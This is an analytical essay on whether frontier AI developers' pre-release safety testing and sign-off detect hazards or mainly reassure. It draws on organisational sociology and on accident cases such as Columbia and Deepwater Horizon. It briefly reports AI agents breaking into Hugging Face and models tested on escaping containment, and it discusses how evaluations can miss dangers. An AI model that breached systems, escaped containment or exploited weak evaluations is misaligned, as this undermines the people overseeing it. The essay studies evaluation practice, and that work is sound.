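# Do AI safety evaluations and release sign-off detect hazards or provide reassurance?

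## What AI developers test before release, and two accounts of why

AI developers test their most capable models before release. Some tests look for abilities that could help a person do severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. Others look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as lying or straying outside an assigned task. The best-known developers, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), also publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks that lists levels of dangerous ability, the tests for them and the company's planned response when a model reaches one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve such policies. After the tests, executives decide whether to release the model, and the company publishes a report on the results.

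Developers say safety evaluations and release sign-off are meant to find hazards before anyone gets hurt. Critics say the process mainly reassures people, and would do so whether or not the tests could find any hazards.

### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's model Astra is a convenient example because the company wrote publicly about testing the model while the tests were still under way.

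The work starts before there is a model to test. For each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI) OpenAI's staff write a threat model, an account of how a model could lead to severe harm. By severe harm the company means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, approves the threat models. Each comes with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity when, given tools, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also gets there if it can devise and carry out new strategies of attack on hardened targets from a stated goal alone. (OpenAI was rewriting this document in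 August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026); in July the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.)

Developers then run capability evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers usually give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes a hacking test in which Newton Cheng, who ran cybersecurity testing at Anthropic, launched a thousand copies of a model, each with instructions to break into a simulated target and steal data.

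On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its model Astra. It published a notice, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the next day. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. This step in testing produces a Capabilities Report, which informs the decision on release. OpenAI planned to publish one with each new model, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

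In red-teaming, the less scripted part of testing, people or programs act as adversaries and search for failures. They mislead the model, draw it into role-play or repeat the same request many times. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that specialist teams at Google DeepMind do this by hand, alongside automated safety evaluations. Developers do most of this work in-house, but outside groups do some of it and may publish their own reports. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that it had four business days with Astra before release.

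If a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, staff also test whether the protections around it hold. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release for a capability rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. A Safeguards Report describes the protections and how well they work. Google has no single test for this. Its engineers attack the company's own security systems, and for a model at a critical level, staff also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) than all the participants in its public bug bounty combined.

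The company then compares the results with the thresholds and conducts an internal review. Both steps precede sign-off, the recorded decision that the company may use the model internally or release it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes more than one such decision, with a safety review required before a model moves from research to use by employees and again before it moves to the public.

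At Anthropic, by contrast, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues check it for flaws, under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. At both companies, executives who are also responsible for the business normally make the decision.

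On release day, the public sees the system card, the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. NPR noted that details of how testers reached their results can be scant. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. These overlap with its system cards but cover all its released models together, along with some that only its employees use. After release, developers monitor their models. Google's staff use what they learn from incidents to improve their tests, and Anthropic has to report in its next Risk Report where its protections departed from what the last one described.

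### What the companies say it is for

All three developers name detection as a purpose. OpenAI writes that its efforts to draw out a model's abilities "are designed to detect the threshold levels of capability" that matter for severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes protocols "to detect the attainment of such capability levels" throughout a model's life. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks" and lists identifying those risks first among its uses.

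The companies' published policies also state purposes other than detecting hazards, including reassurance. Under the heading "Build trust", OpenAI says it consults experts partly "to build confidence that we are meeting our commitments". Google says its framework "enables Google's AI innovation and deployment". Anthropic wants accountability inside and outside the company, as well as a "forcing function", meaning public goals that push staff to do safety work despite competing commercial priorities.

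### The reassurance account

Critics emphasize those few lines. A company that has built a model wants to release it, and several groups could obstruct the release or lose confidence in it. Employees might object or leave. Anthropic gives unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of them, and it hopes that outside reviewers' judgments will influence its staff as well as the public. Board members must oversee decisions based on tests they did not run. Investors and businesses that build products on the model may be exposed to its legal and operational risks, and Stelling and colleagues name both groups among those who could use an assessment of the frameworks.

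Governments are the audience with the most formal demands. Developers who sign the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act must submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices correspond to these requirements. In late September, President Trump unveiled a document in which executives of six AI companies pledged, among other things, to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The document signalled that no regulation would follow for now.

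According to the reassurance account, testing takes its present form because of these audiences. On this view, a test serves its purpose if it lets the developer report no problems in the system card, even if a dangerous model would have produced the same result. This can happen without anyone lying, because testers can be sincere while their organisation gradually learns which tests it can tolerate.

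An obvious objection to the theory that evaluations serve to reassure is that companies sometimes publish alarming results. OpenAI reported that Astra had reached its highest danger level, which would be odd if its only aim were to keep people calm. A critic can reply that candour about one danger makes the rest of the report more believable. That may be true, but if good and bad news count equally in the theory's favour, it no longer predicts anything. The theory needs to be stated more precisely, mainly by defining what "function" means.

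### Three meanings of "function"

People who argue about what safety testing is "for" may mean what the organisation says it is for, what effects it has, planned or not, or why it continues. Anthropic, for instance, credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic welcomes that effect, but it hardly explains why the company's staff still test models today.

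The remaining meaning concerns the effects that keep a practice going. Would a company keep paying for its tests if they still caught hazards but the system cards no longer reassured anybody? Would it keep paying if the tests caught nothing but everybody still found the cards reassuring? If it would keep paying only in the second case, reassurance sustains the practice, whatever the stated policy is. The actual function of a practice, as opposed to its stated one, covers both what it does and which of its effects sustain it.

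The sociologist Robert K. Merton drew the classic version of this distinction in 1949. He separated manifest functions, the consequences that participants intend and recognise, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. His best-known example was the Hopi rain ceremony, which does not bring rain but does bring scattered members of the group together and strengthen their common identity. An observer who checks only the weather will miss this and dismiss the ceremony as superstition. Merton thought such an effect could explain why a practice continues even when it fails at its official purpose.

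Detection and reassurance are both manifest functions, since OpenAI's framework states reassurance as a purpose under its own heading. A narrower kind of reassurance, confidence that goes beyond the evidence, could be latent, because no company declares it as an aim and the people who produce it may not notice that they are doing so.

Safety tests can also both detect hazards and reassure people. OpenAI's August notice on Astra reported a possible hazard and, in the same paragraphs, presented the company as open about its risks. A good test that finds nothing should reassure people, because its result is evidence of safety. When results are good and easy to obtain, testing serves both purposes, and nobody can tell which one takes priority. The purposes conflict when a more thorough test would delay a launch or when the intended audience will dislike a result, so the useful question is which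 purpose prevails in those cases.

### Three jobs that safety work does

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), which draws on research on older industries, divides safety activities into three kinds by the role they perform. Ensurance makes the system itself safer, as when OpenAI cut its training clusters off from the internet after the Hugging Face breach. Assessment improves knowledge about safety, as the evaluations that placed Astra at Critical did. Assurance demonstrates safety, often to people who took no part in the other two. System cards and OpenAI's document for regulators are examples of assurance.

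One activity can serve several of these purposes. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape their own containment. This is assessment, but a hole they find leads to a repair, and a failure to find one will look good in a report. Assurance can also improve safety by accident, as in Rae and Alexander's example of an engineer who finds a bug while trying to prove that a design meets its requirements. They warn about an assumption they find in regulation, that an activity which demonstrates safety would have revealed danger if there were any. When it would not have, the activity gives people more confidence than the knowledge it provides about real problems warrants, which Rae and Alexander call probative blindness.

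In these terms, the hazard-detection account is that evaluations are assessment, and that assessment leads to ensurance. The reassurance account is that evaluations are mainly assurance, whatever the people running them believe.

### A third explanation

On both accounts, developers get roughly what they want from testing. A third possible explanation is weak detection, in which developers sincerely look for hazards but use tests that cannot reliably find them.

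Doubts about safety testing are older than most of the current frameworks. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, feared that lawmakers and executives were relying on safety tests that nobody had yet invented. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in 2026 that it is very hard to make results meaningful outside the test settings. Developers acknowledge similar limits. Google concedes that its risk assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic's researchers argued in November 2026, in a paper that Kumari describes, that tests with a single prompt can miss what a model does over a whole conversation. In their example, no single question looks harmful, but the user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially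 secure partner.

How much a weak test matters depends on what developers do when a model passes. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how developers relied for years on the argument that a model is safe to release if it cannot do dangerous things. Google still treats a model below all its capability levels as an acceptable risk for release, because such a model should lack the abilities that severe harm requires. If a test misses one of those abilities, the developer will therefore make the same release decision, and publish the same reassurance in the system card, as it would if the model really lacked the ability. The process can give false reassurance even if nobody intends it to.

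Tests can be weak for one hazard and quite good for another. Mallen also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and OpenAI's evaluations did flag Astra. But weak detection is sometimes self-serving. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the outside testing group Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting the work short to keep up with competitors. Inconclusive results make this easier, because a tester who would have accepted a clear warning can sincerely conclude, a week before launch, that an ambiguous one shows little.

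## How a safety check can create confidence without finding anything

People who want to find hazards can come to trust a check that gives them almost no information. Sociologists and safety engineers studied how this happens in schools, accounting firms, oil drilling and spaceflight, mostly before anyone tested AI models for danger. Their explanations differ on where the problem starts, so each predicts different evidence in an organisation's records.

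### Procedures that have little to do with the work

An organisation's offices, policies and programmes are meant to coordinate its staff's work, but by the 1970s researchers had repeatedly found that staff did not work as the procedures prescribed. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why organisations kept the procedures anyway. An organisation often adopts a procedure because the law, the courts or public opinion treat it as something any responsible organisation has. Adopting it gives the organisation legitimacy, which helps it get money and staff and protects it from charges of negligence, whether or not the procedure improves the work. For example, econometric analyses help a company justify its plans to investors, "though no one may read, understand, or believe them".

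General rules fit particular cases badly, however, and managers who inspected closely would create a public record of the mismatch. They can avoid this by letting the work depart from the official procedures, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Professionals then work out of their managers' sight, goals become vague and inspections become ceremonial. Hospitals, for example, promise treatment rather than cures and try to ignore information on cure rates. People assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and overlook signs to the contrary. Boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies also accept credentials at face value, partly because trust keeps relationships steadier than inspection does.

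If safety procedures are decoupled from practice, we would expect organisations in one industry to have similar procedures on paper but quite different practices, and to avoid collecting data that would show whether the procedures work. AI developers' safety frameworks do resemble one another, but this is weak evidence of decoupling, because companies facing the same hazard could also converge on the same sensible procedure. It would be stronger evidence if developers kept no data on how often their tests miss hazards.

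Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling where buyers can judge a product for themselves, because the producer then has to make it work. Customers and governments can inspect a car and even discredit it in court, but it is much harder to do this with a high-school graduate. An AI model has some qualities that are easy to judge and others that are not. Customers soon discover whether it writes working code, but they have no practical way to find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Tests of a model's usefulness should therefore reflect what it can actually do, while tests for severe risks can more easily fail to.

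### Work arranged for the auditor

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, saw that a check can also change the work being checked. In *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors cannot inspect everything these organisations do, so they inspect the controls, asking whether a procedure exists, whether staff followed it and whether somebody kept a record. Power called this a ritual of verification. An audit carried out in an orderly way gives people confidence, although hardly anyone can say how well it detects failure.

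Under decoupling, staff produce the paperwork but work as before. Power thought this happened, but he also saw people reshape their work so that it left records an auditor could check. He therefore expected staff to put more effort into what they can document and less into what they cannot, such as experienced judgment. He also expected a failed audit to lead to more auditing, since critics tend to blame the particular audit rather than auditing itself.

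*The Process Safety Audit* (Allford, 2014) gives an example from oil refining. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel examined the company's audits. The audits had mainly checked compliance and whether legally required management systems were in place. The panel saw no sign that BP used the audits to find out whether those systems achieved the level of safety it wanted. One of the panel's ten main recommendations was an effective system for auditing safety performance. Power's theory predicts that recommendation, but so does the ordinary view that BP had audited the wrong things and could learn to audit the right ones.

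### Warnings that become routine

In the accounts of Power and of Meyer and Rowan, the people doing the checks may never come across the hazard. In the case the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), engineers had found the hazard years before the accident. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen hot gas damage such seals on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, they analysed the damage, found a reason to tolerate it and saw the next shuttle return safely. The damage they accepted on one flight became the standard for judging the next. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it could happen without anyone breaking a rule or skipping a review.

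Rae and Alexander trace much the same pattern in the shuttle programme's later reviews of insulating foam. The original requirement was that the external fuel tank shed no debris, but it shed large amounts on the first flight. When foam struck the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat, staff classed the event as an anomaly to be resolved, and they resolved it at the next pre-flight review by discussing the repair. After a later flight had the largest area of tile damage yet, they closed the hazard report as an "accepted risk". In 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and Columbia disintegrated on its way back.

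If normalisation has occurred, the records should show a series of anomalies, each with its own justification, and limits that widened as experience accumulated. An AI developer in this position would loosen a threshold, or the test for it, as its models came close to reaching it. Successive versions of its safety framework would show the change.

Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation is structured keeps information from decision-makers without anyone deliberately concealing it. Large organisations divide work among specialists, so each group sees only part of a problem. Reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy, and doubts get left out. Regulators depend on the organisation for much of their information. The people closest to the hazard may still be worried, whereas under normalisation they have stopped worrying. If structural secrecy contributed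 to an accident, investigators should find that someone inside the organisation knew, or partly knew, about the hazard but was not among those who made the decision.

### When checkers feel they have done enough

For a 1993 article, Brian Pentland observed financial audit teams at work and noticed that they talked about getting "comfortable" with a client's figures. No team can examine every transaction, and no rule specifies exactly how much evidence is enough, so auditors stop partly because more work no longer feels necessary. According to *ICT in Auditing*, a later work that draws on Pentland, auditors base their opinions on this feeling of comfort as well as on reasoning. Confidence can grow at every step without anybody looking at the accounts again, as junior staff sign their working papers, senior staff rely on those signatures, and a partner signs an opinion that investors rely on.

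How long a check lasts then depends on how uneasy the checker feels, and tidy records or a pleasant client might end it early. This is a prediction about individuals, so it could hold even in an organisation that follows its procedures and has no history of ignoring warnings.

*Fear and Auditing*, from Smith School of Business, describes a field study of 44 professionals in the French branch of a large audit firm. Bertrand Malsch and two colleagues found that auditors often feared getting it wrong and rarely showed signs of comfort until the end of an audit. Fear may keep people looking for longer, but it may also make them readier to accept the first good reason to stop.

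Health and safety audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster and served more as a source of comfort, according to research by Ben Hutchinson that Bateman cites in the magazine *Safeguard*. NHS Providers' *Culture and problem sensing* similarly warns the leaders of English hospitals against taking comfort in getting most things right when the significant minority of things that go wrong should disturb them.

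### Probative blindness

All of these processes can result in probative blindness, where an activity gives people more confidence in safety than its findings about real problems warrant. Rae and Alexander set three requirements for it. First, someone must carry out a specific activity at a particular time, so a test that nobody ran does not count. Second, someone must intend or believe that the activity will provide new information about safety, which rules out most poster campaigns. Third, the beliefs about safety held by the organisation's decision-makers must stay the same afterwards. A technique cannot be probatively blind in itself, because the same test may be informative for one team but not another.

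Rae and Alexander looked for such activities in the official reports on four cases: the failure of two Boeing 787 batteries in January 2013, the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and the deaths of four young installers in an Australian government scheme to insulate homes. They excluded activities that fitted a rival explanation, such as a warning that managers understood but did not act on. The remaining activities had gone wrong in four ways.

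Sometimes the checkers missed the hazard. GS Yuasa, which made the Boeing batteries, drove a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this single documented test that the failure would not spread to other cells. The test used a development unit, was not run at the battery's maximum operating temperature, and did not fully match the set-up in the aircraft. The company also scanned every finished battery for defects, but at a resolution too coarse to show them. Of the four cases, this comes closest to weak detection, because the company apparently meant its tests seriously but they could not have found the hazard. In Australia, officials lost sight of a hazard after industry representatives had told them of deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation. After a series of risk workshops, the project's risk register left out training, competence and workplace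 safety.

Checkers who find an anomaly may also blame the test. They may repeat it until it passes, change the analysis, or decide afterwards that the result was acceptable. During Columbia's last flight, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from the foam strike, and it predicted dangerous damage. They believed the prediction was too high and used their own judgment to lower it. They had some reason to distrust Crater, because nobody had validated it for a strike of this kind. But a tool used outside its range is as likely to underestimate damage as to exaggerate it. The engineers asked for images of the shuttle to reduce the uncertainty, but nobody passed the request on.

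Another failing is to be sceptical only of bad news. Columbia's managers wanted engineers to prove that the foam strike had made the flight unsafe, rather than that it was still safe. Reassuring claims received less scrutiny. A briefing before an earlier flight had concluded that the fuel tank was safe to fly, and an accompanying report put the chance of losing no foam from the area in question at 99 per cent. That calculation left out several known losses and counted flights without a record as flights without a loss. A review after the accident estimated the chance of losing foam there at 10 per cent.

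Uncertainty can disappear as people pass results on. The engineers who assessed the damage to the space shuttle Columbia were not very confident in their findings, but the mission managers took the analysis as confirmation that the damage did not matter. This broadly fits Vaughan's account of structural secrecy.

### The Deepwater Horizon pressure tests

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon were preparing to cap and leave an exploratory well in the Gulf of Mexico. They had to find out whether the cement in the well was keeping out the high-pressure oil and gas in the rock. They had a good test for this, called a negative pressure test, in which the crew reduces the pressure inside the drill pipe to zero and watches. If the cement holds, nothing flows and the pressure stays at zero. If it leaks, fluid enters from the rock, and the crew sees either a flow or a rise in pressure.

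On the first attempt, the crew could not bring the pressure all the way down, and it rose during the test. On the second and third attempts, they got it down, but it rose again both times. The ordinary interpretation of these results was that the cement was leaking.

The crew looked for another explanation and proposed a "bladder effect", in which pressure in the riser, the wide pipe around the drill pipe, was squeezing the drill pipe and raising the pressure inside. Nobody had known of such an effect before. If it had been real, the rise in pressure would not have been evidence about the cement.

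They then tried a revised test on the kill line, one of several smaller pipes that circulate fluid in the well. The procedure was legitimate and was specified in the most recent drilling permit, but it made sense only if the kill line and the drill pipe were at the same pressure. The drill pipe pressure stayed high throughout while the kill line pressure stayed low, which indicated a leak. The crew took the low reading as a pass. The well blew out later that day, and eleven people died.

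The test could distinguish a sound seal from a leaking one quite well, but only if the crew interpreted the results correctly. Instead, they attributed a rise in pressure to the bladder effect and took a steady low reading in the other pipe as a pass, so it is hard to think of a plausible result that would have made them reject the cement. An auditor who checked only whether they had run the required test would have found nothing missing.

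They had also expected the cement to pass. Laboratory staff had tested samples three times and found the cement unstable under the test conditions, and each time people blamed the test. A fourth test finished only after the cement was in the well. Another team on the rig was ready to run a cement bond log, a different check on the seal, but flew back to shore because a standard decision tree called for only the pressure tests. On the day of the accident, people on board held a ceremony to celebrate seven years without an injury that cost working time.

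### Seven conditions

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness. They draw them from the same four cases and present them as "cautious hypotheses rather than proven conclusions".

- People already believe that the system is safe. GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar cells in service, and none of them had ever overheated out of control. Its partner Thales used its figures, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the aviation regulator reviewed the result knowing that all three had found the battery safe.
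- Attention moves from safety to compliance. The American investigators' report on one of the battery fires uses the word "compliance" 58 times and "risk" 18 times, mostly to describe work that had met the rules and turned out to be inadequate.
- Success means finding no problems, so people set out to demonstrate safety instead of investigating it.
- Managers badly want certainty. In all four cases senior people were concerned about safety and asked for reassurance, and their staff supplied it.
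- The checkers lack the skills, information or tools for the job. The engineer who ran Crater for Columbia had used it only twice before.
- Safety staff work apart from the people who design or operate the system. The Australian officials held a formal consultation with the insulation industry and invited no electricians, although the work carried a risk of electrocution, which later killed two installers who were using metal staples with foil insulation.
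- It would be hard to act on bad news. The Australian scheme had a starting date that officials treated as non-negotiable, and a new problem with the Boeing battery would have undone a long and expensive approval.

A manager's concern can make a safety check worse. A chief executive who anxiously asks whether a model is safe may get a reassuring answer when he needs an account of what the testers still do not know.

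Several of these conditions are easy to recognise at an AI developer. Bad news does more damage when the company has already announced a launch date, and SecureBio's four business days with OpenAI's Astra might count as too little capacity. But these conditions don't show that the tests were unable to detect hazards. Rae and Alexander think the conditions prevail in many, if not most, organisations that work with safety-critical systems, and most of those organisations presumably find some of their hazards.

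### What the accident cases cannot settle

A sound check on a safe system may also leave everyone's beliefs where they were. Suppose engineers are 95 per cent sure that a system is safe. A good test passes 99 per cent of safe systems and 10 per cent of dangerous ones, so after a pass they can be about 99.5 per cent sure. A poor test passes 99 per cent of safe systems but also 95 per cent of dangerous ones, so after a pass they should be only about 95.2 per cent sure. Either way they go ahead, and an outsider sees a test, a pass and no change of plan. The two tests would have given different results only if the system had been dangerous.

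Rae and Alexander require that beliefs stay the same after a blind safety check, but unchanged beliefs alone cannot prove that a check is blind. The requirement also doesn't fit their own definition perfectly, because a worthless test can make people more confident, which is a change of belief. It works tolerably well in their four cases, where the hazard was real and a sound check should have changed somebody's mind. But they also propose to study everyday safety work and to treat unchanged beliefs there as evidence of blindness. Many of the systems in everyday work will be safe, so if an AI developer's tests never delay a release, the tests might be useless or the models might be safe.

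Rae and Alexander picked major accidents because investigators had documented them in depth, so every check they describe came before something went wrong. They did not compare these with checks in which a team worked under the same conditions and caught the hazard. They also accepted the investigators' claims about causes without questioning them, although the investigators knew how things had ended. The bladder effect looks like a poor excuse after a blowout, but other crews have probably explained away odd readings and been right. The cases are good evidence that sincere, skilled people can turn a failed test into a pass, and they show in detail how this happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

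### Checks that do improve safety

People need assurance, and sometimes they deserve it. A passenger cannot test an aircraft's batteries, so somebody else has to test them and report the result. Rae and Alexander themselves call the double purpose of assessing and assuring "normal and necessary". Meyer and Rowan are milder than many people who cite them. They write that the confidence ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent" and may be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best. Staff who commit to the ceremony also commit to making things work behind it. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations are effective overall.

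An organisation may also start to follow a procedure it adopted for show. A company might hire safety staff to please a regulator, for example, and the staff might then try to do the job properly. Sociologists call this closing of the gap between procedure and practice recoupling, and it can be painful. In a 2010 study, Tim Hallett followed an American elementary school whose new principal began to enforce accountability rules that had previously meant little in the classroom. Practice moved closer to the rules, but teachers lost the routines they relied on and the school fell into turmoil.

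*Culture follows structure*, by HSSIB, the body that investigates safety in England's health services, is more optimistic. It credits formal safety management with transformative reductions in harm in aviation, nuclear power and rail, and stresses that named senior people were accountable and that regulators made the structures compulsory. But those industries also got better machines in the same decades and learned from many accidents, so the formal structures are unlikely to explain all of the reduction.

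More detailed evidence comes from hospitals. *Understanding how and why audits work* (Hut-Mossel, Ahaus and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 85 papers. Sixty-one dealt with clinical audits, in which staff usually measure their own practice, change something and measure again. The other 24 covered accreditation, certification and peer review. It was a "realist" review, a type that examines why a programme works in some places and not in others rather than estimating its average effect.

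Audits imposed by outsiders prompted hospitals to improve, but the gains levelled off. Members of a focus group with experience of audits thought this happened after about three years. Audits started by staff were more likely to bring lasting change. It helped if a respected colleague led the work and if staff felt the problem was urgent. Audits also helped people with little authority make their case. Without a hand-washing audit, one participant would never have told a doctor to wash their hands, and staff elsewhere used an accreditation's recommendations to persuade their board of directors.

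Some of the findings fit Power's argument. Staff put little effort into audits they saw as mandatory exercises. While dealing with the auditors, hospitals sometimes paused other improvements that staff thought were more relevant to patients.

This evidence is not strong, because the 85 papers include only one randomised trial and two controlled studies, and nearly all the rest are case studies or descriptions. Hut-Mossel and colleagues rated 30 of them as low in quality. Hospitals are also probably more likely to write up an audit that went well, so the sample may over-represent successes, just as Rae and Alexander's over-represents disasters. Johnston, Davies and colleagues, however, report in *Managing Clinical Audit* that almost a decade after Britain's National Health Service formally introduced audit, few of the expected benefits had appeared and most of the activity was haphazard and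 unfocused.

Audits can even counter the normalisation of deviance. Allford, reporting on a survey of large multinational companies that run hazardous plants in Europe, writes that audits can expose sites that have come to treat deviant practice as normal, for example by letting a temporary way of operating become permanent. This is plausible, since a visitor may notice what the regular staff no longer see. The companies had the most trouble with follow-up, and still struggled to act promptly and effectively on what their auditors found. Because they were describing their own audits, the favourable findings need some discounting, though the admission about follow-up probably does not.

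A developer that tests an AI model for catastrophic risks, such as whether it could help someone kill thousands of people, has no figure to check its test against. Hospital staff who audit their own work have a great advantage because they can count what they are trying to improve. In one of the reviewed studies, junior doctors checked the records of 100 patients and found that the hospital had documented contact with the patient's regular doctor in only 55 per cent of cases. They set their colleagues a target of 80 per cent and could look at the records again later to see whether anything had changed.

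## How to tell hazard detection from reassurance

Nobody knows how many hazards an AI model contains, so outsiders have to judge what a developer's tests accomplish by how the developer runs and responds to them. A clean result is little help, because a careless search can produce one as easily as a thorough search of a safe model. The useful evidence comes from situations where a developer using tests to detect hazards would act differently from one using them to provide reassurance.

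### What each account predicts

| What to look at | Hazard detection | Reassurance | Weak detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where testing effort goes | To the dangers that would do most harm or that staff understand least | To whatever the audience asks about and a report can display | To the dangers for which staff already have a test |
| When tests happen | Early enough to change the decision | Late, or after executives have in effect decided | Early enough in principle, though the results may be too unclear to use |
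| Whether staff fix pass criteria beforehand | Yes, and they keep to them when the result is bad | Criteria stay vague, or move once results arrive | Often yes, but for a measure that has little to do with the danger |
| What follows a bad result | Repair, restriction or delay, even when it is expensive | A retest, a new interpretation or softer wording | Repair or delay if the result is clear, and release if it is ambiguous |
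| What the developer publishes | Failures and known error rates alongside good results | Good results and the amount of testing done | An honest report that overrates the tests |
| What changes after a missed hazard | Staff find out why the test missed it and fix the test | Statements and procedures change, and the test changes only if the audience insists | Staff are surprised and try to build a better test, which may also be weak |

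A real developer will probably match different columns in different rows, and its cybersecurity tests might detect hazards while its biology tests are weak.

Testing effort is easy to observe but can be misread, so it is more informative to ask what people worked on. On the Deepwater Horizon, the control system of the blowout preventer, a device meant to seal the well in an emergency, had a 472-page quantitative risk assessment. Investigators later concluded that the device failed because the pipe had buckled and was hard to cut, which Rae and Alexander note the assessment had not considered. The assessment's length shows that people worked hard, which is compatible with all three accounts. In the Australian insulation scheme, auditors inspected fewer than one per cent of installations before October 2009 and gave priority to checking paperwork for fraud, because fraud was what worried officials.

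A test that finishes after a release decision cannot have informed it, so it can't count as a reason for the release. The British military's Nimrod aircraft had been in service for years when the fleet received a safety case, shortly before Nimrod XV230 crashed in Afghanistan. According to the later review, the people who wrote the safety case began with the belief that the Nimrod was safe. A late test can still find hazards, and developers learn useful things from monitoring released models.

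Without a pass criterion, almost nothing can fail an evaluation. Investigators of the Boeing battery fires complained that the battery inspections had no objective criteria. The manufacturer rejected fewer than one battery in a hundred in those inspections. But a criterion only helps if it stays fixed, and an AI developer can revise its own safety framework.

What a company publishes is harder to interpret. A developer may leave out the details of a biological weapons evaluation to hide how limited the testing was, or to keep dangerous information from terrorists.

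The last row of the table is the most useful for telling weak detection from reassurance. The two look alike for most of a model's life, because a weak test seldom gives a bad result and outsiders get few chances to see how staff would respond to one. The difference shows when an accident or an outside researcher reveals a hazard that the test missed. People who were sincerely looking for hazards will want to know why their test failed, while people who mainly needed confidence will have to restore it, and a new committee or a longer report may be enough for that.

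A better safety test also restores outsiders' confidence, so a company that cares only about reassuring them may build one while they are watching. Changes that outsiders would not notice are therefore better evidence that the company is trying to detect hazards. For example, staff might run the improved test on models the company already sells, where a pass gains the company little and a failure would be embarrassing.

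The insulation scheme did badly here. After the first installer died, officials briefed the responsible minister three times in four days. They described the risk of electrocution from foil insulation and recommended keeping foil in the programme, where it stayed for several more months. The officials may have believed what they wrote, but they had just learned that their risk assessment had failed, and they used the next one to justify carrying on.

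### How much one observation is worth

A likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of evidence. It is the probability of an observation if one account is true, divided by its probability if a rival account is true:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability under detection ÷ probability under reassurance)

The probabilities in this example are invented. An observer starts with even odds, 1 to 1, between detection and reassurance. They think a developer that really looks for hazards would publish a clean report 90 per cent of the time, and a developer that only wants to reassure would do so 95 per cent of the time. One clean report multiplies the odds of detection by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Ten independent clean reports reduce the odds to about 0.58 to 1, which lowers the observer's confidence in detection from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. Each clean report counts slightly against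 detection because a developer that really looks for hazards should find them a little more often.

Now one of the developer's tests gives a bad result, and the developer delays the launch at great cost. If the probability of such a delay after a bad result is 0.30 under detection and 0.05 under reassurance, the likelihood ratio is 6. This one delay raises the odds in favor of detection from 0.58 to about 3.5, which more than reverses the effect of ten clean reports.

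Using the same numbers, if a company gets a bad result and doesn't delay the launch, the ratio is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. One such case is only weak evidence against hazard detection, since even a conscientious developer can often fix the problem without delaying. Six such cases would cancel out the evidence from the costly delay.

The ratio depends heavily on the 0.05, the assumed probability that a developer interested only in reassurance would delay a launch. Some companies might delay because a well-publicised delay impresses regulators. If the probability were 0.15, the ratio would fall from 6 to 2. A delay that the company never announced would be stronger evidence of hazard detection, if an outsider could learn of it.

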